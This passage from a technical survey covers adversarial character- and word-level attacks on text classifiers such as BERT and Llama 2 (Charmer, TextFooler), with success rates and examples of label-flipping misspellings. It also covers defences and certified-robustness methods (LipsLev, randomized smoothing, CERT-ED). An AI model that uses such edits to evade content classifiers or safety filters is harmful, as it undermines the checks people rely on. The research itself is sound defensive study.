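Some shortcut of this kind is unavoidable. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the most harmful set of at most m replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose output is a convex function of the embeddings. A fast exact method would also solve the subset-sum problem (deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total), for which nobody knows a fast method.

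They also showed when a greedy search must come close to the best attack. Let f(S) be the highest score that the adversary can give the wrong label by changing only the positions in the set S. Adding positions can never lower f. The function is submodular if it also has diminishing returns, so that a new position x adds at least as much to a small set X as to any larger set Y that contains it:

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

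Suppose the best m changes together raise the score by G. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must raise it by at least G/m when made first, and the greedy choice does at least as well. The same reasoning applies to the rest of G, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × G, which is less than G/e. The search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the possible gain, or about 63%. For three edits, it achieves at least 70%.

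Since 63% of the largest possible gain may be too little to change the label, a failed attack doesn't by itself prove that a text is safe. But if greedy search raises the score by g, no set of m changes can raise it by more than about 1.58g. If that is also too little to change the label, the failed search is a certificate that no set of m changes will succeed.

However, Lei and colleagues proved submodularity only under two narrow sets of conditions. The first requires a convolutional network whose windows do not overlap, whose output weights are never negative, and whose permitted replacements never lower any filter's response. The second requires a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave, non-decreasing activation function. BERT and Llama 2 meet neither set. Charmer's insertions and deletions also shift the rest of the text, so its edits are not simply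 replacements at fixed positions.

Their experiments suggest that greedy search can fall well short on ordinary networks. When attacks could replace up to a fifth of the words, greedy search, which changes one word at a time, succeeded on 28.4% of news articles against a convolutional network. A variant that used gradients to pick five words and then tried combinations of replacements for them succeeded on 45.4%, in about a fifth of the time. Part of the difference may come from random noise that the researchers left on in the network, because this noise can hide the effect of changing a single word.

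### Results on BERT and Llama 2

The next table compares Charmer with the word-replacement attack TextFooler. Success is the percentage of correctly classified texts that the attack made the model mislabel, and edits are the average character-level Levenshtein distance. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. On QNLI, MNLI and RTE, the adversary may change only one of the two texts.

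| Model and task | Charmer, success | Charmer, edits | TextFooler, success | TextFooler, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 98.51 | 3.68 | 78.98 | 53.18 |
| BERT, QNLI | 97.68 | 1.94 | 80.64 | 23.42 |
| BERT, SST | 100.00 | 1.47 | 95.16 | 17.17 |
| BERT, RTE | 97.01 | 1.55 | 79.60 | 7.42 |
| BERT, MNLI | 100.00 | 1.14 | 92.26 | 9.83 |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 93.51 | 2.40 | 64.04 | 18.03 |
| Llama 2, SST | 95.47 | 2.55 | 85.79 | 20.91 |
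| Llama 2, RTE | 97.10 | 1.68 | 86.41 | 8.92 |

Charmer needed fewer than four edits on average on AG News, where an item can run to 844 characters, and usually one or two on the shorter texts. Comparing edit distances favours Charmer, because TextFooler changes whole words and does not try to keep the number of character edits low. Success rates are the fairer comparison, and Charmer's were higher in every row.

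Abad Rocamora and colleagues gave the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, questions such as whether a review was positive or negative, and took the label with the higher next-token probability as its answer. To save time, they used a version of Charmer that keeps only one slot per edit. Although Llama 2 is larger than BERT, it was hardly more robust.

Charmer depends heavily on being able to query the model it attacks and see its scores. Texts built against one model fooled another at most 55.48% of the time, and at most 9.77% on AG News, so an adversary without that access would do much worse than the results in the table.

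### Dropping one rule at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then ran Charmer on SST against BERT with each of the two typo defences. They started with five rules from the earlier papers and removed each in turn while keeping the other four. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Rules on the adversary | Word recogniser | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| May edit words of fewer than four characters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
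| May edit the same word more than once | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| May edit a word's last character | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| May edit a word's first character | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| May use characters other than lower-case letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| No rules | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Under all five rules, attacks on the codes almost never succeeded. Allowing spaces, punctuation and other symbols raised the success rate against them from 0.96% to 98.09%. Spaces are especially damaging because both defences process the text word by word. When the adversary changed "astounding" to "asto nding", the table treated it as two words and coded them as "also" and "nothing". The recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running". The same change raised the success rate against the codes from 2.93% to 96.63% on MNLI and from 1.05% to 94.62% on QNLI.

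These results are consistent with the figures of Jones and colleagues, whose exact accuracy covers every text in the space they defined. Charmer's successes lie almost entirely outside that space. Inside it, Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of correctly classified sentences, while exhaustive testing of the original system found a harmful misspelling for about 2.9%. Charmer may therefore have missed some errors, although the two experiments used different SST sentences.

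Researchers disagree about which set of allowed edits is realistic. The rules on first and last letters keep each word recognisable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an adversary can spoil a word if the sentence keeps its meaning. Readers easily understand "ch rming", and real attacks do insert spaces. But unrestricted edits sometimes produce a different word. One of Charmer's successful attacks on MNLI changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits", and it is debatable whether the original label still applies. The 100% in the last row includes cases like this.

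The row for last characters is harder to dismiss because a wrong final letter is an ordinary typing error, and allowing it defeated the codes on 71.72% of sentences. The table could be rebuilt to cover such errors, but many more words would then share misspellings. If first letters could change as well, "cat", "hat" and "bat" would all be linked. The groups would grow, and clean accuracy, already ten points down, would probably fall further. Spaces are a more basic problem, because a table that codes each word separately cannot recognise two fragments as one word.

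### Training against character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was the more promising defence if it used character edits. In the experiment described earlier, training BERT on word replacements raised the success rate of one-character attacks by 3.32 points. The rate after training is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 4.87 points, so the increase is good evidence that the training did not help but weak evidence that it did harm.

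Success rates also exclude sentences that a model gets wrong before any attack. Across all SST sentences, normally trained BERT classified about 33% correctly after the worst edit Charmer found. Accuracy was 26% after training on word replacements and 69% after training on character edits.

Charmer is slow to train with because the number of model runs it needs depends on the length of each text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster search called LEAF for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one embedding space. LEAF tries inserting a space at 50 random positions, picks the position where this does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training keeps the embedding of the edited caption close to the one the original model gave the unedited caption. In a trial on a small CLIP model,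 attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with LEAF and 118 seconds with Charmer, and the resulting accuracies under attack were 59.8% and 60.2%, respectively.

The researchers tested a larger CLIP model on AG News by matching each item to the most similar of four pictures, one per topic. Training on single harmful edits raised accuracy under a one-edit Charmer attack from 44.5% to 63.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.7% to 78.0%. Training on random edits alone added 9.9 points, so searching for harmful edits accounted for about half of the gain. Although the trained model had seen only single edits in training, it did better than the untrained model at every budget up to five edits. The untrained model's accuracy was close to 0% from four edits on.

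LEAF also needed a ban on edits that create new English words during training. Without it, training lowered the model's image classification accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5% on a standard test. The attack in the AG News test could make such edits.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, apply the same idea to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large pretrained model by adjusting only a small set of weights. For each training text, one version of their method lists single-character edits and uses gradients to choose the most harmful. They report better accuracy on text with character-level and word-level noise, particularly when training examples are scarce. They aim to resist everyday noise, a weaker requirement than classifying the text correctly under every permitted edit.

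LEAF's figures are also accuracies under attack, and the attack used for testing closely resembles the one used for training. The 2019 SST character model looked robust under the same conditions until exhaustive testing showed that its accuracy was 25.8%. LEAF searches by running the model on real edited texts, so misleading gradients cannot inflate its results in the same way, but the true worst-case accuracy could still be well below 63.3%.

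## Certifying character insertions, deletions and substitutions

If the adversary may insert, delete or substitute any character, an input can have up to 33,742 texts within one edit on SST and 85,686 on AG News, more than a hundred times as many as under the keyboard rule. Allowing a second edit would multiply the AG News maximum by more than 40,000, because most pairs of single edits produce a new text.

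Insertions can do as much harm as substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe a BERT model that classified a news item beginning "Elections in Spain" as "World". Inserting a digit to make "E2lections in Spain" changed the label to "Sci/Tech", with 98.6% confidence. Their 2025 method, LipsLev, certifies simpler networks against insertions, deletions and substitutions. It calculates how much one edit can change the classifier's scores, so it doesn't need a list of edited texts.

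### Why stretching fails when the length changes

Huang and colleagues' stretched region covers larger edit budgets only if no edit changes the coordinates of any other character. Insertions and deletions don't meet this condition because they shift every character after them.

The word "stop", with an empty fifth place, becomes "estop" when e is added at the front and "sto" when p is deleted. Both edits together give "esto", which has o in the fourth place and nothing in the fifth. But adding the changes from the two single edits to "stop" puts o minus p in the fourth place and p in the fifth. This sum doesn't match "esto", so the stretched region isn't guaranteed to contain "esto".

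For comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted IBP to a budget of one edit. They ran the network on every edited text up to the layer that adds up the positions, recorded the lowest and highest value of each total, and applied the interval rules to the last layer. On AG News this took 31.5 seconds per item, slightly longer than exhaustive testing (29.1 seconds), and certified 29.10% of items, less than half of the exhaustive figure. They did not try training a network with these limits because some training texts would require tens of thousands of runs.

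### A limit on the change per edit

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. That multiple is a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the usual definition, which compares lists of numbers, does not apply directly to text. LipsLev instead measures the change in the input by Levenshtein distance.

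Let the margin g(S) be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one on text S. If G is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then for any edited text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × Levenshtein distance between S and S′

An adversary with k edits can therefore lower the margin by at most kG, so the wrong label cannot tie or win as long as g(S) is greater than kG. The certified radius is g(S) / G, rounded down. If g(S) is an exact multiple of G, the last edit could produce a tie, so a strict guarantee covers one fewer edit. With more than two labels, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each wrong label.

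This calculation takes one run of the network per text, however many edits are allowed. At one edit, LipsLev was 900 to 138,000 times faster than exhaustive testing, depending on the dataset and the network.

### The constant, layer by layer

Finding G requires a distance between sequences of vectors, because the network represents a text as one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). Inserting or deleting a vector adds the size of that vector to a total, and replacing one vector with another adds the size of the difference between them. The distance is the smallest total that can turn one sequence into the other. The researchers tried three measures of size: the sum of the absolute entries (p = 1), the ordinary length (p = 2) and the largest absolute entry (p = ∞).

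Each layer then contributes a factor:

G = M(E) × M(K) × M(W)

M(E) is the size of the largest embedding or the largest difference between two embeddings, whichever is greater. It limits the ERP distance that one character edit can cause. M(K) limits how much the convolution can increase that distance, and a network with several convolutional layers has one such factor for each. The ReLU function and the sums over positions add no further factors. M(W) limits how much a change in these sums can change the margin once the final weights are applied.

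### A worked example with three letters

Suppose the alphabet has three letters with one-number embeddings, a = 1.0, b = 0.4 and c = −0.5. The network processes one letter at a time and has two filters, ReLU(e) and ReLU(−e), where e is the letter's embedding. The positive score is the sum of the first filter's outputs over the text, and the negative score is the sum of the second filter's outputs.

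For "aabaabaa" the positive score is 6 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 6.8 and the negative score is 0, so the margin is 6.8. The largest embedding has size 1.0 and the largest difference between embeddings, for a and c, is 1.5, so M(E) is 1.5. Neither filter's output can change by more than the embedding does, so M(K) is 1 when p = ∞. If each total can change by some amount, their difference can change by twice that amount, so M(W) is 2. The product G is 3.0, and 6.8 / 3.0 = 2.27, which rounds down to a certified radius of 2.

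The most harmful single edit replaces an "a" with a "c". It lowers the positive score by 1.0 and raises the negative score by 0.5, so the margin falls by 1.5, half the largest drop the constant allows.

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin that the constant guarantees | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −2.2 | −5.2 | −8.2 |
| Smallest margin on any real text | 6.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

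The true robust radius is 4, so the classifier labels every edited text correctly at budgets of 3 and 4. LipsLev cannot prove this because multiplying the factors allows for a single edit that changes both totals by 1.5, and no such edit exists.

The published method reduces this slack slightly by taking into account which characters the text contains. In a text of eleven b's, no substitution changes an embedding by more than 0.9, and no inserted letter has a size above 1.0. The embedding factor therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so G is 2.0. With a margin of 4.4, the certified radius is 2, compared with 1 under the general constant.

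### Training with the constant held at one

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that multiplying layer constants usually gives an overly pessimistic result for an ordinary network. A tighter estimate would not be enough on its own, because ordinary training does nothing to make the margin large relative to the constant.

With ordinary training, the SST networks had values of G from 129 to 2,850, depending on the measure of size, so certifying a sentence against even one edit would have required a margin above 129. The researchers certified none of the sentences. They then added G to the training loss as a penalty. Weak penalties left certified accuracy at or near zero, and the strongest one produced networks that gave almost every sentence the same label.

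LipsLev instead divides the output of every layer by that layer's constant throughout training. G therefore cannot exceed one, and the certified radius is at least the margin rounded down, apart from exact ties. During training, this prevents the network from enlarging its margins just by scaling up its weights, so it has to learn features that separate the labels by more than a few edits can undo. Dividing a finished network's scores in the same way would not improve any certificate, because the margin would shrink in proportion.

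Holding the constant at one lowered the network's clean accuracy on held-out SST sentences from 86.1–89.0% with ordinary training to 62.8–66.6%. Always giving the more common label would score 55.7%. The constrained network's clean and certified accuracy both fell as the number of convolutional layers rose from one to four. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that the training signal fades as it passes back through the constrained layers.

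### Results at one and two edits

The main tests used networks with one convolutional layer, about the size of Huang and colleagues' SST character model. They covered SST, AG News, IMDB and Fake-News, a collection of long articles labelled reliable or unreliable. The figures below are percentages of test texts, averaged over three training runs. For each collection, they are for the measure of size that gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The attack is Charmer, which tries real edits at the positions that look most vulnerable.

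| Collection | Clean | Attack, 1 edit | Exhaustive, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST | 69.69 | 45.26 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

Exhaustive testing at two edits ran out of time on all four collections. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles because testing all the single edits of an article took more than 16 minutes on average.

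A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 56% on SST and 25% on AG News, however many edits were allowed. LipsLev falls well below this baseline on SST even at one edit. On AG News, it is above the baseline at one edit and below it at two.

At one edit, the adapted version of IBP certified 61.50% of reviews on the same IMDB network, almost twice as many as LipsLev. The two methods tied on Fake-News and were within half a point on SST, while LipsLev was ahead by almost ten points on AG News. IBP's results have little practical value, because exhaustive testing takes no longer and gives the exact answer, but they show how many robust texts LipsLev can fail to certify.

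### How close the attack came

At one edit, attack accuracy and exhaustive accuracy differed by at most 0.17 points across the four collections and three measures of size. With HotFlip, the difference was 26 points for Huang and colleagues' normally trained SST character model, although that was at three edits. A strong attack can therefore give a close estimate of worst-case accuracy, at least for single edits on small networks.

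The design of these networks gives some reason to expect a good estimate at two edits as well. They add up the filter outputs over all positions and then apply fixed weights, so each window of five or ten characters contributes separately to the margin. Two edits far enough apart affect different windows, so together they reduce the margin by exactly the sum of their separate reductions. Charmer's step-by-step search suits effects that add up, but it could still miss pairs of edits within the same window, where the effects may not add up. This reasoning does not extend to deeper networks, whose later layers mix information from distant positions.

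### Real loss and loose proof

Brau and colleagues distinguish between a robust model, whose answer does not change under small edits, and a certifiable one, for which one can prove this. A model can be either without being the other. When certified accuracy falls, some texts have lost their certificate because an edit changes the model's answer, and others because the proof is too weak.

At one edit, the drop from clean to exhaustive accuracy comes from edits that actually make the classifier wrong, and the further drop to certified accuracy comes from the loose proof. At two edits, the attack gives only a minimum for the real loss, and the rest of the drop could come from either cause.

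| Points lost from clean accuracy | Real, 1 edit | Loose proof, 1 edit | Real, 2 edits (at least) | Undecided, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 12.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| SST | 24.5 | 26.5 | 43.6 | 24.3 |
| IMDB | 7.1 | 36.1 | 14.8 | 53.9 |
| Fake-News | 6.0 | 0.7 | 18.7 | 4.0 |

If the attack estimates robustness nearly as well at two edits as at one, most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the proof failing to certify robust examples. IMDB would be the clearest case, because its certified accuracy fell from 74.57% to 5.90%, while the best attack left accuracy at 59.77%.

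Certified accuracy came closest to exhaustive accuracy on Fake-News, where, with one edit allowed, the two differed by a single article in one of the three training runs. LipsLev is fast enough that the researchers could also certify 1,000 Fake-News articles at budgets of up to ten edits.

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 95.90 | 88.93 | 75.97 | 56.33 | 38.50 | 24.13 | 15.83 | 11.30 | 7.47 | 5.50 | 4.27 |

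The curve falls fastest at the third edit, by almost 20 points, and then flattens. With the constant held at one, an article loses its certificate roughly when the number of allowed edits reaches the article's margin, so the curve's shape mainly reflects the distribution of margins. More than half of the articles had margins above three, and about 4% had margins above ten. The researchers did not test attacks of more than two edits on these articles, so it is unknown how much of the later fall reflects a real loss of accuracy under attack.

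### Longer texts were easier to certify

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to certify at one edit, even though they have larger perturbation spaces.

| Average length in characters | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, exhaustive testing | 248.4 | 221.4 |
| AG News, LipsLev | 258.9 | 228.0 |
| SST, exhaustive testing | 109.5 | 93.2 |
| SST, LipsLev | 126.8 | 98.3 |

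They suggest that one character is less likely to change the meaning of a longer text. The network's arithmetic is consistent with this. In the three-letter example, each additional a raises the margin by 1.0, but the worst edit lowers it by 1.5 however long the text is. An edit affects a fixed number of windows, while evidence for the label can build up over the whole text.

Exhaustive testing shows the same pattern as LipsLev, so the proof is not the only cause. Part of the pattern may come from clean accuracy, because short texts may be harder to classify, and texts that the classifier mislabels before any edit count as not passing.

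One edit lowered the network's exhaustive accuracy by 24.5 points on SST's single sentences but by only 7.1 on IMDB's full-length reviews, although the IMDB spaces are much larger. The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

### Tokenizers

LipsLev applies to character-level convolutional networks. To extend it to transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, researchers would first need a limit on how many subword tokens one character edit can change.

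*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much noise changes the token sequence on average for five families of tokenizers. At a noise rate of 0.1, character noise changed the sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, and word noise changed it by 9% to 11%. Part of this difference is probably because a text has several characters per word, so the same rate means more character edits. These figures are averages, but a certificate must also hold in the worst case.

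Nidhögg (2026) proves worst-case limits in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*. Byte-pair encoding is a common type of tokenizer that starts from single symbols and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merge rules. One edit can affect a merge, which affects the next one, and so on along the text. With one set of six rules, the tokenizer cuts "aabbaabbaabb" into three copies of "aabb". Adding a b at the front turns these into three copies of "baab" followed by a b, so every token changes. The same happens however often "aabb" repeats, so no constant limits how many of this tokenizer's tokens one edit can change.

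A constant limit exists if every rule that creates a token ranks above every rule that uses it. With m rules, one edit changes at most (m + 1)(m + 2) / 2 tokens, counting token insertions, deletions and substitutions. The 50,000 merge rules of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, meet this condition, and the formula gives about 1.25 billion tokens, far more than any text GPT-2 can process. GPT-2's actual limit may be much lower, because the formula has to cover the worst possible list of 50,000 rules. GPT-2 also splits a text into word-like pieces before merging. Nidhögg leaves out this step, which should confine most changes to a word or two.

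### Attention

Standard attention layers are a separate obstacle because they have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. They compare tokens by multiplying their vectors together, and Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) explain in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that these products have no upper limit. Their design restricts the size of the vectors and changes the attention formula so that a constant exists. They prove that such networks can approximate any function that obeys the same limits, but not that training will find a good approximation.

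Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained modified transformers with up to 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz constant below 10, their largest model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the calculated constant rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for a useful certificate. That figure is probably a poor guide to how the model behaves. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the modified model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. As with LipsLev on IMDB, the product of layer constants appears to be far above any change that real inputs cause.

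These transformer constants measure changes in vectors, so a certificate for character edits would also need a limit for the tokenizer. Random deletion needs no such constant or limit for any part of the model. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses it to certify classifiers against insertions, deletions and substitutions, with guarantees that hold with high probability.

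## Guarantees from randomly masking or deleting words

The certificates described so far require an analysis of the network's layers, and they have worked only on small networks. Randomized smoothing instead classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and gives the text the label that most copies receive. If the majority is large enough, an adversary who can make only a few edits cannot change the label. This guarantee does not depend on how the network works inside, so researchers can certify large pretrained models such as BERT.

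### Why a few edits can change only a few votes

Suppose a program deletes each word of a text with a probability of 90%. An AG News item has 38 words on average, so about four remain. If an adversary replaces two of the 38 words, the program deletes both replacements from 81% of copies (0.9 × 0.9). The same deletions in the original text would leave the same words. Only the other 19% of copies contain an edited word, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 19 percentage points.

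If 90% of copies of the original are labeled "World" and 10% "Business", the two edits can at worst change these shares to 71% and 29%, so "World" still wins. In general, if each word is deleted with probability p and r words are replaced, each share changes by at most 1 − pʳ. The top label's lead over the runner-up can shrink by up to twice that, because the runner-up may gain every vote the top label loses.

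The bound does not depend on which words the adversary changes or what replaces them, so it can be computed without listing the possible edited texts. The classifier must label fragments accurately, so researchers train it on texts with words removed at the same rate as at test time.

Computing the exact vote shares would require classifying every possible fragment, and a 38-word text has 2³⁸ (about 275 billion). Researchers instead classify a few thousand copies with words randomly masked or deleted, then use standard statistical methods to bound the true shares. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability, often 95%.

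### From synonym lists to any replacement word

Early versions for text altered the copies by substitution. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with one chosen at random from up to 100 related words. If "film" and "movie" have the same set of related words, an adversary who swaps one for the other doesn't affect the copies. If the two sets share 98 words out of 100, the swap can change at most 2% of copies. Ten such swaps leave at least 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of copies unaffected, so a lead of 37 percentage points is enough for a certificate.

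On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT against an adversary who could replace every word at once with a listed synonym. The word-replacement attack TextFooler cut an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1% accuracy. With a convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified 81.16%, only slightly more than the 79.74% they obtained with Jia and colleagues' interval method, so most of the improvement came from being able to use BERT.

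Using more related words per word narrows the gap between clean and certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With 20 related words per word, the convolutional network had 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy, because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000, clean accuracy was 67.54% and certified accuracy was 65.13%. The copies overlapped almost completely, but the replacements had destroyed much of the meaning.

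A certificate of this kind no longer holds if the adversary uses a word that isn't on the list, such as a misspelling. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) present a method that doesn't need a list, RanMASK, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. It randomly replaces a fixed share of the words with [MASK], the symbol that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. Any change to a word counts as one edit, whether it replaces "grades" with "scores" or "football" with "fo0tba1l".

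If a text has h words, k of them stay visible, and the adversary changes d, the chance that all the visible words are unchanged is C(h − d, k) / C(h, k). For a 40-word text with four visible words and five changes, this is 52,360 / 91,390, or 57%. The correct label could therefore lose up to 43 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues subtract somewhat less because they multiply the 43 points by β, the chance that a copy showing at least one of the five words had the correct label before the change. They estimate β by averaging over random choices of words and find that it almost equals the label's overall vote share. But an adversary doesn't choose words at random, and β may be close to 1 for the words that matter most. With a vote share of 90%, their estimate certifies five changed words in this example, while setting β to 1, the safe value, certifies only four. Their radii may therefore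 be slightly too large.

The RanMASK paper reports that more than half of AG News items were certified against changes to any five words, and more than half of SST sentences against changes to any two. Hiding more words raises the certified radius, which is the number of word changes the guarantee covers, but lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News falls from 96.2% with 40% of words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden, while the median radius rises from one word to five. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

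### Why deletion also covers insertions

Masking preserves the number of words, so masked copies of a 38-word text and a 39-word text can never match, and inserting a single word voids the certificate. Random deletion can produce matching copies from texts of different lengths. For example, "stocks fell sharply today" and "stocks fell very sharply today" can both shrink to "stocks sharply". Copies of the longer sentence lose "very" 90% of the time, and when they do, they have exactly the same distribution as copies of the shorter one. The guarantee covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the random step only deletes words.

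Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, developed this method for text from an earlier one for detecting malware. Let μ₁ be a lower limit on the top label's vote share, μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and p_del the deletion probability. The certified radius is

r = log to base p_del of (2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2, rounded down

This rearranges the earlier condition, which requires the lead μ₁ − μ₂ to be at least 2(1 − p_delʳ). With 90% deletion and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the fraction is (2 + 0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.6. The guarantee covers four edits, because 0.9⁴ = 0.656 is above 0.6, but not five, because 0.9⁵ = 0.590 is below it. The unrounded logarithm is 4.85, which rounds down to a radius of 4.

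Substitutions determine this result because each one removes a word and adds another. The same votes would guarantee the label against up to five insertions if an adversary could only insert words, or up to 15 deletions if it could only delete them.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. With μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, the fraction is one half, so the radius is the largest r for which p_delʳ is at least one half, meaning that at least half of the copies lose every edited word. The maximum radius is three edits at 80% deletion (0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.8⁴ = 0.410), six at 90% and 13 at 95%.

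Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran tests on five collections with RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but improved pretraining. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used SpamAssassin (emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). The table compares the ceiling with the median certified radius, measured in words.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN | SatNews |
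|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The researchers highlight one deletion rate for each dataset: 80% for AG News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other three. At those rates, the median radius is 2 on AG News, 2 on IMDB, 6 on SpamAssassin, 6 on LUN and 8 on SatNews, so only SpamAssassin and LUN reach the maximum for their rates. A radius of 6 at 90% deletion requires a lead of almost 94 percentage points. At least half of the SpamAssassin emails had such a lead, even though an average copy kept only 23 of 228 words.

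When the median certified radius equals the largest radius the deletion rate allows, a higher rate can raise it. On SpamAssassin, increasing the rate from 90% to 95% raised the median from six to ten and left clean accuracy at 97.81%. On AG News, the same change left the median at three and lowered clean accuracy from 91.72% to 87.75%, because copies of a short item kept only about two words and the votes were more divided. At 99% deletion, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word item are empty, and accuracy was 25.05%, no better than guessing among four topics.

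The radius doesn't depend only on text length. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median radius at 90% deletion was two, compared with six for the emails. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that a single adjective or a "not" can determine the sentiment of a review, whereas evidence of fake news is usually spread across an article.

### Counting the texts that a guarantee covers

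A radius of two edits covers more texts if the adversary may insert and delete words than if it may only substitute them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of guarantee by certified cardinality, the number of texts within the certified radius. They assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words, any of which may appear anywhere in a text.

For a 38-word item and up to two substitutions, the number is

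1 + 38 × 50,264 + 703 × 50,264² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹²

CERT-ED's guarantee on AG News covered a median of at least 4.5 × 10¹² texts, including those produced by insertions and deletions. The true median is perhaps ten times higher, because this figure comes from a lower bound that is quick to compute.

If each of the 38 words had only one permitted synonym, up to two substitutions would produce 742 texts. Freely substituting up to two words produces more than two billion times as many, and this difference comes entirely from the list of permitted words. Two free character edits in the longest item tested in 2025 allow a few billion texts, while two free word substitutions in an average news item allow hundreds of times more.

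RoBERTa with deletion provably gave the same prediction for trillions of versions of a typical news item, which is further evidence that accuracy need not fall much even when a huge number of altered versions are allowed.

However, some of the covered texts should have a different label. A certificate that covers both "a good film" and "a bad film" guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label, so a large radius on a sentiment task could be a defect. SAFER's guarantee is more useful there because it allows words to change only to listed synonyms. It also covers changes to every word of a review, so neither guarantee includes the other.

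CERT-ED's guarantees covered more texts than RanMASK's on the four datasets with longer texts, and CERT-ED was more accurate on them at the deletion and masking rates the researchers highlight. On SatNews, its guarantees covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts at the same certified accuracy. RanMASK did better on AG News at the higher rates, probably because masks show where the remaining words were in the original text, which helps when only a few are left.

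### Deleting more from longer texts

*AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with text length, because no single rate suits both a ten-word text and a thousand-word one. About the same number of words remain in every long text, 23 in the main IMDB test. A 231-word review loses 90% of its words, a 460-word review loses 95% and a 920-word review loses 97.5%. Shorter reviews also lose 90%, since a lower rate could leave them with no certificate.

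The proof becomes harder because inserting one word now slightly changes the probability of deleting every other word. Computing the certificate requires checking every way of dividing the allowed edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, and assuming in each case that the top label's votes come from the fragments whose probability falls most.

A variant called AdaptDel+ groups training texts by length and, for each group, searches for the number of surviving words that gives the largest radius, subject to a minimum certified accuracy. The table compares both with CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 90%. The last column gives the median certified cardinality as a power of ten.

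| Collection and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean radius | Texts covered, power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, fixed rate | 88.26 | 2.35 | 14.5 |
| IMDB, AdaptDel | 87.99 | 2.86 | 14.8 |
| IMDB, AdaptDel+ | 88.06 | 2.77 | 14.0 |
| SpamAssassin, fixed rate | 97.81 | 5.03 | 38.7 |
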